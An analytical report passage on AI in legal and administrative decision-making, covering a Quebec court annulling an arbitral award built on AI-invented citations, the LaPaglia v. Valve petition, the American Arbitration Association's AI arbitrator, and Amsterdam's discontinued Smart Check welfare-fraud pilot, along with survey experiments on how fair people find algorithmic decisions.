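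Hidden AI use can therefore cause a grievance in arbitration that it can't cause in court. The losing side may say the arbitrator was careless, as critics said of the judges in the two withdrawn US rulings, but it may also say it never agreed to let a machine decide. In 2025 losing parties took this complaint to courts in California and Quebec, and only the Quebec court ruled on it. That November the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US provider, began offering an AI arbitrator to parties who ask for one.

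### A care home's late claim

Centre de Santé Osman cares for adults on behalf of a public health authority in Montreal that is now part of Santé Québec, the province's health agency. Osman signed two contracts with the authority in August 2019, but its first client didn't arrive until July 2022. It wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for keeping its beds ready. The authority refused for the last time on November 3, 2021.

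Under the national agreement that governs such homes, Osman then had 90 days to object in writing. Its association, ARIHQ, sent the objection on August 1, 2024, almost three years later. The authority said this was too late, and the dispute went to Michel Jeanniot, a sole arbitrator from the agreement's list of ten. He heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on August 8 because of the missed deadline, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

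ARIHQ and Osman argued that the deadline itself was unlawful because Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and doesn't let contracts change that period. Jeanniot answered that a strict deadline is valid if both sides negotiated it, citing an article by a legal scholar, three court rulings and an earlier award.

Nobody could find the article, and the rulings and the earlier award do not exist. The reference numbers given for the three court rulings belong to unrelated cases. Jeanniot had cited the earlier award as an example of a time limit set by contract, but the nearest match was a tribunal decision against a Concordia University employee who had missed a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code.

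### Why the court annulled the award

On April 22, 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this was the first publicly reported ruling to annul an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

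Sheehan did not find that Jeanniot's result was wrong, and a Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator misread the law. Jeanniot could have cited a genuine precedent, since the province's Court of Appeal had already enforced a construction contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so the result wasn't inevitable.

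Sheehan annulled the award because Jeanniot had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed on. The health authority objected that Quebec's code does not list AI use as a ground for annulment, and that the court needed an expert witness to conclude that he had used AI. Sheehan replied that any serious breach of the agreed procedure is enough. A civil court only has to find a fact more likely than not, and the reference numbers showed that the cases were invented. Every legal source in Jeanniot's own reasoning was fictitious, and Sheehan thought it inevitable to conclude that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

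Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not delegate the writing of an award. Parties choose an arbitrator for expertise and experience, and may expect that person to decide. Writing is also part of deciding, and he quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that a decision-maker often discovers that a first impression was mistaken only when trying to set out the reasons for it. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion. He also quoted a warning that parties will abandon arbitration if courts ignore broken rules. Arbitrators may still use clerks, research assistants or translation software, provided that they remain responsible for the reasons.

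He also warned that the public could lose confidence in the courts if it believed that an opaque machine, not a person, had decided a case. He cited no evidence of public opinion, but the experiments on judges partly support his concern, at least for algorithms that decide alone. Part of his description of the technology is out of date. He wrote that information typed into an AI tool goes into its database and may appear in answers to other users, which isn't true of systems built to keep data private, like the one the English tax judge used.

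Perceived legitimacy was also part of the legal test. Sheehan called the breach serious partly because it was likely to damage the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally. He added that a party could reasonably believe that a proper look at the case law would have changed Jeanniot's mind. Both points concern what a reasonable party would think. In this case, the side that lost the arbitration wanted the award annulled, while the side that won defended it in court despite its invented cases.

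The court said an award with some wrong references, or one an arbitrator drafted with AI's help, could still survive if the AI's part was minimal or concerned a minor issue. Courts must weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award. Sheehan noted that in an ordinary appeal, where a court can examine the merits, a sound decision might stand despite such a breach. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

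Other countries might not follow Quebec. In England, according to Mayer Brown, a challenger must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. That would have been harder for Osman, given the genuine precedent against it. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award under US federal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

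### The arbitrator's own account

Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review*, as quoted by Mayer Brown. He said he had written the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the agreement, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add more authorities. He admitted he had not checked them and said he had trusted the service in good faith. The judgment does not include this explanation and lists no lawyer for him.

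If this is true, Jeanniot used AI after making the decision, as did the judge in Cartagena whose ruling Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld. Asking a program for footnotes also delegates much less than asking it to decide a case. The invented citations fit both accounts, so Sheehan's inference that Jeanniot had delegated the decision is weaker than his inference that Jeanniot had used AI.

His ruling is still persuasive if we accept Jeanniot's version. An arbitrator who decides first, then asks an AI for supporting cases and doesn't read them, has skipped the stage at which the case law might have changed his mind. A real search could have led him to the arbitrator who had disagreed. The Cartagena judge, by contrast, had already considered the precedents, and he published ChatGPT's answers.

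### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia buys computer games on Steam, an online store owned by Valve. He claimed that Valve had used its market power to overcharge him by $3,266.72, and his contract with Steam required arbitration under the AAA. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim and those of 22 other customers together over ten days in December 2024, and rejected them all on January 7, 2025.

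LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, his lawyer, Morrow (2025), made two complaints unrelated to AI: that the contract barred Saydah from combining the cases without everyone's consent, and that Saydah had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. The third complaint was that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

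The evidence for this was circumstantial. During a break, Saydah had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write a short article about his aviation club. He had also said he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. The hearing transcript ran to 2,000 pages, yet he issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas and New Year in between. The award contained unsourced statements about the games industry that neither side had put in evidence. A law clerk also pasted one paragraph into ChatGPT and asked who had written it, and the reply was that AI probably had.

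Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a club newsletter may still write his own awards, and an arbitrator in a hurry can draft during the hearing. ChatGPT's assessment is very weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text, and the awkwardness and repetition it flagged are just as typical of a tired human.

The unsourced statements are the best evidence, though not quite for the reason Morrow gave. Morrow treated a remark about horror on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, as a typical AI invention, but Roblox users publish many horror games. Another of the statements was that Sony and Microsoft had joined forces on cloud gaming "just last year", but they announced that partnership in May 2019, more than five years before the award. The sentence seems to come from an old text, which a chatbot could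 have reproduced or a person could have copied from a website. Either way, Saydah used material that the parties had no chance to dispute.

Morrow argued that the contract promised a neutral arbitrator and a written statement of reasons, and that the parties understood those reasons to be a human's. The petition compared AI to an impostor who had sat on an arbitration panel in an earlier case. An appeals court annulled that panel's award because nobody could tell how much he had influenced the other arbitrators. If courts accepted this comparison, a party would have to prove only that AI took part in the decision, not that it changed the result.

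In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California never considered the argument. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition on December 9 because she had no power to hear it. The federal law on arbitration doesn't by itself let federal courts review awards. LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law in the petition itself or more than $75,000 at stake. The amount at stake was zero because the arbitrator had awarded nothing, and even with tripled damages LaPaglia had sought only $9,800.16 in the arbitration. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

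The dismissal therefore left open whether Saydah used AI and whether he was allowed to. It also means US federal courts may seldom answer such questions in small disputes, the ones providers are keenest to automate. Those challenges will mostly go to state courts.

### How a party could prove hidden use

In Quebec, Osman and ARIHQ could prove AI use because Jeanniot hadn't checked a few references. An arbitrator who had removed the false citations and kept the rest of the AI-generated text would have left no such evidence. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI when there are no glaring hallucinations. Jeffrey Hamera, a lawyer quoted in the article, called the case "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator had been so careless.

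LaPaglia's petition shows how little evidence of AI use a party has when an award cites no invented cases. The parties can study the award and remember what the arbitrator said informally, but they can't see drafts, notes or prompts. The secrecy of deliberations, which Sheehan treated as a reason not to consult a machine, also hides an arbitrator's use of one. A lawyer told Bloomberg Government that nobody knows how many arbitrators use AI, because arbitration is confidential.

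A party can ask the AAA to remove an arbitrator for failing to do the job properly, but only before the award. Afterwards, the AAA's rules generally allow corrections of clerical or arithmetical errors, but not changes to the merits. The law firm Adams and Reese concludes that a party who suspects that AI improperly influenced an award may have little choice but to go to court. The evidence usually appears in the award itself, so suspicion tends to arise too late for a remedy cheaper than court.

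Exposure is therefore a threat mainly to careless arbitrators. A careful arbitrator who relies heavily on AI risks little by not disclosing it, while one who discloses minor use gives the losing party an argument against the award.

### An arbitrator that both sides ask for

The American Arbitration Association avoids this problem with its AI arbitrator by telling the parties about the AI before they agree to it. The association announced the arbitrator on November 3, 2025, in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. It handles two-party construction disputes that need no hearing or live witnesses. The association trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

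According to the American Arbitration Association's user guide, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, and otherwise a human arbitrator hears the case as usual.

| Step | Who does it | What the parties see |
|---|---|---|
| File claims and evidence | The parties | Their submissions |
| Summarise each side's claims and submissions | AI | The summary, which they check and confirm |
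| Analyse the evidence, apply the law and draft an award | AI | Nothing |
| Review the analysis, revise the draft if necessary and issue the award | A human arbitrator with special training | The final award |

An AAA party can check the AI summary and notice that it omits an important letter before anyone decides, whereas an English litigant has no way to guard against such an omission. Checking the summary may also reassure people that someone has understood their side. In the Robot Court experiments, a hearing made an AI judge seem fairer, and checking a summary could have a similar though probably smaller effect, but nobody appears to have tested this.

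The guide describes the system as "not a black box", but the parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell from the finished award whether the human arbitrator rewrote half the draft or signed it after ten minutes. The association says the human is responsible for catching the AI's mistakes and that every award is the human's own. It doesn't say how often its arbitrators change the draft, which would best show whether they are exercising judgment. The parties may not mind, since even a brief human check satisfied participants in the 2026 follow-up to Robot Court.

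The result is still an AI-assisted decision, but the human does much less of the work than a judge who asks for a summary. Under Sheehan's reasoning, a reviewer who starts from a finished draft loses the test of having to write the reasons. The Quebec court might still uphold such an award. It annulled Jeanniot's award because he departed from the procedure the parties had agreed on, whereas AAA parties agree to have a machine write the first draft.

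French law is stricter on this point. According to Mayer Brown, it allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, and an award could be annulled if AI had effectively decided the case. In the United States, Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award without human sign-off would be of questionable validity. The AAA's human reviewer therefore matters legally as well as for how legitimate the award appears.

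The association's guide reports that early testing made cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. The association told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%. The guide and the launch announcement don't give the number of cases, and in February 2026 Bloomberg Government described the system's use as limited. Outsiders can't tell whether parties who have a choice want the AI arbitrator without knowing how many have been offered it and how many have accepted.

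The AAA plans to extend the system to higher-value claims and more industries, and expects it to reach consumer and employment disputes, where consent means less. Two building firms can weigh up the offer with lawyers, but LaPaglia agreed to arbitration by accepting a game store's terms. If companies put AI arbitration into such terms, customers and workers will formally agree to it without having considered it. Worker-side lawyers already see employment arbitration as tilted towards employers, and they would probably see a system picked by the employer as no better. The AAA currently requires both parties to opt in, but this protects people only if they choose after a dispute arises and can refuse without penalty.

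### What arbitration users accept

In their 2025 survey, Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case asked people who work in or use international arbitration about AI. Respondents expected its use to grow, especially for research and document review. They largely accepted arbitrators using it for administrative and procedural tasks, but strongly resisted its use for tasks that require judgment. The Lithuanian respondents who wanted the most automation in the search for information made a similar distinction.

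The AAA's system crosses that line because it analyses evidence and drafts the award. But the survey asked about arbitration in general, and much international arbitration concerns sums large enough to justify a panel of expensive lawyers. A subcontractor owed a few thousand dollars may prefer a quick, cheap decision to one that costs more than the debt.

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) describes a study with Jus Mundi, a legal research company, in which arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly greater trust in it than those who don't. The title suggests that using AI makes people trust it, but people who trust AI are also more likely to use it. The association sells an AI arbitrator, so it has an interest in the first explanation. Schilke and Reimann's experiments give another reason for caution, because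 participants who often used AI trusted people who admitted using it no more than other participants did.

The closest experimental test of an AI arbitrator is the Robot Court case of the smudged camera lens. Participants rated even the human arbitrator in that case less fair than the judges in the other two cases, so arbitration may have less perceived fairness to lose than a court does. The experiment did not vary whether the parties had chosen the algorithm, so it can't show how much their consent affects perceived fairness.

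Satisfaction ratings from the AAA's users wouldn't settle the matter either, because only people comfortable with an AI arbitrator will choose one, and they are likely to rate it more highly than people who had it imposed on them. The AAA could learn more by surveying both sides before and after the award and comparing the losers' answers with those of losers in ordinary cases.

### What arbitrators are asked to disclose

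In its guidance, the AAA asks arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and disclose their use of AI tools to the parties, Bloomberg Government reports. This goes further than the interim guidance for US federal judges, who need only consider disclosure. JAMS, a competitor, offers AI transcription but had issued guidelines only for disputes about AI systems.

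Elsewhere the rules are mostly voluntary. Daily Jus (2025), an arbitration blog, describes a non-binding guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators that calls for human oversight, transparency and record-keeping when AI affects an arbitrator's reasoning. In October 2025 several major institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce and the London Court of International Arbitration, had no binding rules on AI. Mayer Brown lists bodies in Stockholm, Vienna and China among those that have issued guidelines.

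A voluntary guideline has little effect on an arbitrator who ignores it, but the parties can make it binding by writing it into their agreement. An arbitrator who broke it would then breach the agreed procedure, the ground on which the Quebec award was annulled. Mayer Brown advises parties to settle the rules for AI at the start of each case, and arbitrators to record how they use it. Unlike a note at the end of a judgment, early disclosure lets the parties object while the arbitrator can still do without the tool.

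California has gone beyond guidelines with SB 574, which became law on September 30, 2026. Arbitrators may not delegate decision-making to generative AI and must take full responsibility for their awards, according to *SB 574*, a summary by the bill tracker GovBuddy. The July version of the bill would have required judicial officers to disclose whether they had relied on generative AI to research or draft a legal determination, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Its main rule for arbitrators was the ban on delegation.

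An earlier text, discussed in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, also required arbitrators to tell the parties before using AI-generated information from outside the record. This requirement would have covered what LaPaglia alleged about the games industry, but a party could have enforced it only after finding out that AI was the source.

The AAA opposed the bill. The Daily Journal argued that the earlier text, which forbade arbitrators to delegate "any part" of their decision-making, would make the AI arbitrator virtually unusable in California. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which requires states to respect arbitration agreements. California courts may have to decide whether a human who revises an AI's draft has delegated part of the decision, and whether it matters that both sides asked for the AI.

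## Government agencies: survey experiments and Amsterdam's welfare pilot

The AAA's AI arbitrator decides a dispute between two building firms only if both agree to it, so either can insist on a human. Someone who applies for a visa, a daycare place or welfare has no such choice, because only one office can decide. Most of what researchers know about how people see AI in these decisions comes from vignette experiments. Amsterdam's evidence is rarer, because the city tried a model on real welfare applications and let outsiders examine it.

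### Politicians, an AI system or both

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich asked 572 people how legitimate they found the way the European Union divides up its annual budget. The participants were unpaid volunteers from a German research panel, surveyed in April 2019, and 59% had a higher education. Everyone read a text of about 250 words and saw the same pie chart of spending. Only the last paragraph of the text varied. It attributed the budget to EU politicians (the current practice), to an AI system alone, or to politicians who passed a budget suggested by an AI system.

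The researchers split legitimacy into three parts. "Input" legitimacy is whether citizens have a say, "throughput" legitimacy is whether the process is fair and appropriate, and "output" legitimacy is whether the decision achieves its goals and people accept it. The table shows how much ratings on five-point scales changed when the process included AI.

| | AI alone, compared with politicians | AI suggests and politicians decide, compared with politicians |
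|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| I accept the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

All the losses for AI alone are statistically significant. Starke and Lünich expected people to think an AI system would produce better results than politicians, but participants had less faith in the same pie chart when the AI system had made it alone.

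When politicians kept the final decision, the only statistically significant loss was in the first row, which measures whether the public has a say. The experiments on judges also found that leaving the final decision to a human protects fairness ratings, but they didn't measure whether the public has a say, which people don't generally expect in a criminal trial. Starke and Lünich suggest that people see AI systems as even more remote from voters than EU politicians, who scored only 1.90 out of 5 for giving the public a say. A welfare office could therefore keep a caseworker in charge and be seen as fair, but still leave people feeling that nobody had consulted them about what counts as suspicious.

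### How much the official has to do

A human who makes the "final decision" may analyze the case afresh or just sign off. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested this difference with 1,598 Americans recruited through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Each participant read about three decisions: police choosing an area of a city in which to search everyone for weapons, a school picking the applicants most likely to graduate, and an immigration officer sending refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Participants weren't told the outcomes. They rated the fairness of each procedure and the accuracy of the prediction behind it from 1 to 7.

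| Who analyses the case and decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official, without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official, who always does a separate analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official, who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm, which the official can't override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The most popular arrangement was an official who uses an algorithm but also does their own analysis. People seem to like it mainly because they expect two analyses to be more accurate than one. Controlling for accuracy ratings removed most of its advantage over the unaided official, but hardly changed the penalty for the algorithm deciding alone. That differs somewhat from Robot Court, where beliefs about accuracy seemed to explain part of the gap. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach are right, proving that a system is accurate will not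 make people comfortable with full automation.

The third row is more troubling because an official who usually follows the algorithm scored only 0.05 points below one who works without it. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a true penalty of about 0.2 points, but a large one is unlikely. The result fits the 2026 follow-up to Robot Court, which Hermstrüwer also worked on, where even a brief human review satisfied people. An agency that wanted to look fair at the lowest cost could keep the official and drop most of the checking.

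The sample was 63% male and unusually well educated. All four arrangements scored above the midpoint of the scale, so participants rated even the algorithm that nobody could override as more fair than unfair. The researchers also asked whether participants would want the procedure used if they were personally affected, and the answers differed little from those about the general public. But participants only imagined being in a search zone, and people actually in one might answer differently.

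### The kind of decision

People object to automation more in some government agencies than in others. The police scenario scored lower for fairness than the other two overall, and the unaided official scored particularly low there. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an earlier experiment on traffic enforcement, by Miller and Keiser, in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested few Black officers in the local force. So how people compare a machine with a human official depends partly on how much they trust the official.

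Perceived fairness also depends on the task. In a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, also in that review, public employees thought humans were fairer than algorithms at complex tasks that are hard to quantify, but thought algorithms were fairer at simple ones. The evidence on stakes is contradictory. Araujo and colleagues found that people judged algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, whereas the gap in favor of humans in the Robot Court study was, if anything, largest for the prison sentence.

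Studies can reach different results even for the same kind of decision. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students rated an algorithm fairer and less biased than a human committee for university admissions. In a later German experiment, people who read about a student applying for a master's degree rated an automated decision about half a point less fair than a human one when the letter gave no reasons. Students' own views of admissions committees may explain the difference, but neither result shows this. The later experiment, the largest on public decisions discussed here, also shows what an agency can do about the gap.

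### Reasons in the letter

For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) recruited 4,250 people who matched the German population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about decisions in three cases: an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and an application to a master's program.

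The experiment varied who decided in the way a real letter might, which brings it closer to a real disclosure than most vignettes. One version ended with an official's signature, and the other opened with a sentence stating that the decision was entirely automated and had no signature. Strictly, the comparison still measures an attribution effect, because readers learn from the signature that a human decided. But citizens see signed letters so often that it also comes close to measuring a disclosure effect.

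The researchers also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, the refusal either stood alone or came with one of four explanations:

- A formula: the office had followed the applicable regulations.
- A general rule: the office allocates places according to the capacity of the chosen centres.
- The rule and a cause: the centres the mother had chosen had no free place.
- The rule and a "counterfactual", a statement of what would have changed the result: she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

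Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table, calculated from the study's regression estimates, compares each letter with a signed letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons given | Signed by an official | Fully automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Formula | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
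| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |

Explaining the individual case raised the ratings of both kinds of letter, but it raised the automated letter's rating more, which narrowed the gap by about two thirds. In Robot Court, by contrast, a hearing and easily traceable reasoning made both judges look fairer without narrowing the gap between them. The two results may be compatible, because Robot Court told participants only that the judge's reasoning was easy to follow, whereas these letters gave the applicant the reason for her refusal. Such a reason may matter more when the decision is automated, since a reader may already suspect that the software did not take the details of her case into account.

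Agencies that plan to add a standard sentence risk widening the gap between signed and automated letters. The formula helped the signed letter slightly more than the automated one, and in the daycare case the gap was 0.81 with the formula and 0.63 with no reasons.

Henning and Langenbach conclude that specific reasons effectively closed the gap for the asylum seeker and the student. This is convincing for the student, where the remaining differences were 0.06 and 0.08 points. For the asylum seeker, they were 0.18 and 0.22 points, about the same as the gap across all three cases, and the researchers count the gap as closed only because it was no longer statistically significant. In the daycare case, significant gaps of 0.26 and 0.36 points remained.

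The daycare case was also the only one in which people preferred one of the two specific explanations. They would rather hear that no places were free than what the mother could have done differently, perhaps because the second sounds like blame. Parents also rated the decision less fair than people without children did, a small sign that people with nothing at stake judge more leniently.

An automated letter with a specific reason scored higher than a signed letter with no reason or only the formula. Offices that send only the formula could therefore seem fairer if they automated and gave specific reasons, but they could gain more by having an official write the reason. The vignettes also assume that the reason is true. A daycare office knows whether a centre is full, but there may be no comparable reason for a decision based on a pattern that a model learned from thousands of old files.

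### Seeing the algorithm or understanding it

An agency can be transparent about a complicated model by publishing it or by explaining its results. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested both approaches in two experiments, one about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and one about suspected welfare fraud, where they have more. Each experiment varied accessibility (whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm) and explainability (whether people learn why it reached its result). Explainability had the stronger effect on trust.

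This supports de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's guess that a short justification would do more for legitimacy than source code. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) confirmed that explanations raise trust but found that access to the code mattered as well. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, therefore lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on the original study. The replication took place in a different cultural setting, so access may matter more in some countries than others. Few citizens anywhere would read the code, but some may be reassured that an expert could.

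Any kind of explanation may increase trust in an algorithmic recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to give recommendations to the public, and tested it on representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. In the first experiment, people trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to follow it when it came with an explanation, whether that covered the procedure, the rationale or both. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content.

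Henning and Langenbach's results only partly fit this. Their empty formula raised ratings, but a specific reason raised them two to four times as much. A mother refused a daycare place can't ignore the decision, so she may read the reasons more critically than someone given police advice, who is free to ignore it. If effort alone earns trust, an agency could gain it with an uninformative explanation.

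The content of a notice can also reduce trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment with a welfare scenario and 1,198 responses. People who read a favourable account of the AI trusted the government 0.67 points more than a baseline group, while those whose text raised the problem of assessing the AI's decisions trusted it 0.40 points less. Texts about the state's dependence on AI and about contesting the AI's decisions also seemed to lower trust, by 0.24 and 0.20 points, but those differences could be due to chance.

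The three critical texts also greatly increased people's feeling that they were losing control, by 1.1 to 1.3 points, and even the favourable text may have increased it by 0.2. Trust in the government and a sense of control can therefore move in opposite directions, and an agency that measured only trust would have a reason to leave the difficulties out of its notices.

### Why Amsterdam wanted an algorithm

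When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

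In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. Officials estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Amsterdam officials had reason to expect distrust. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the law did not balance fraud detection fairly against the right to privacy. In a separate scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents during a search for childcare benefits fraud that used an algorithm to build risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the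 scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam set out to do better with Smart Check, choosing a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular factors. The model used 15 data points, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56.

### What the city disclosed, and to whom

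The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed and approved Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not approve it. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned for the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

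The city described the model to the public in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch title), lists the kinds of data the model used and the human checks. After the model flagged an application, one employee would decide whether it needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The decision would therefore be AI-assisted, with far more human work than participants in the vignettes required. The entry doesn't mention notifying the applicants whose files the model would score.

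Amsterdam gave journalists more information than it gave the public. Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, according to its account of its methods, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city complied at once, though similar requests elsewhere had taken over a year. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also from Lighthouse Reports, attributes this openness to the city's confidence that it had designed a fair system. Privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and when the city reran parts of its own analysis, the results didn't match exactly.

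### The people it was meant for

City staff presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and their advocates. Members were sceptical from the start. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that they wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them.

In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer variables in the model and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age. Two more meetings did not persuade the council, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate". The council then stopped taking part, and the city went ahead.

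Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about benefits and feared another scandal. He may be right, and an advisory body of campaigners does not necessarily represent all 35,000 recipients. But the council's main objection was about proportion, and a clearer explanation of how the model reached its scores would not have answered it.

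The city's later account, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, leaves out the disagreement. It cites Smart Check as an example of participation, credits the council with "valuable input" and notes that the algorithm was eventually discontinued. The same page quotes one of the city's participation rules, which is to explain a project's choices honestly and clearly.

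### The bias tests and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. How biased the model looked depended on what the city counted. These are Lighthouse's figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
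| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing to warrant it | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the second measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, but by the third, its flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. When groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, evening out one measure will widen the gap on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

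Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew. De Zwart warned in a letter that the model might still treat particular groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background.

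The model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months in 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse, April to July according to the register). It flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding the ones that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

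Part of this was fixable. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they checked, so the model probably overestimated how many applications needed investigation and a higher threshold would have helped. Lighthouse could not explain the reversed bias as easily. It also reported that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

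De Koning's team wanted another year or so, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

### What openness gained and cost

Testing, more than openness, stopped Amsterdam's biased system before it did much harm, and the city could have tested it in secret. Rotterdam, whose fraud model Lighthouse also investigated, told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so secrecy didn't make testing more likely there.

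Openness let the Participation Council improve the city's variables and let outsiders confirm the city's findings and add to them. Lighthouse found the problem with parents, which the city said it hadn't looked for. Openness also made the results harder for the city to tolerate. Groot Wassink's explanation was about what he could defend in public, and once the figures were known he had little room to ask for another year.

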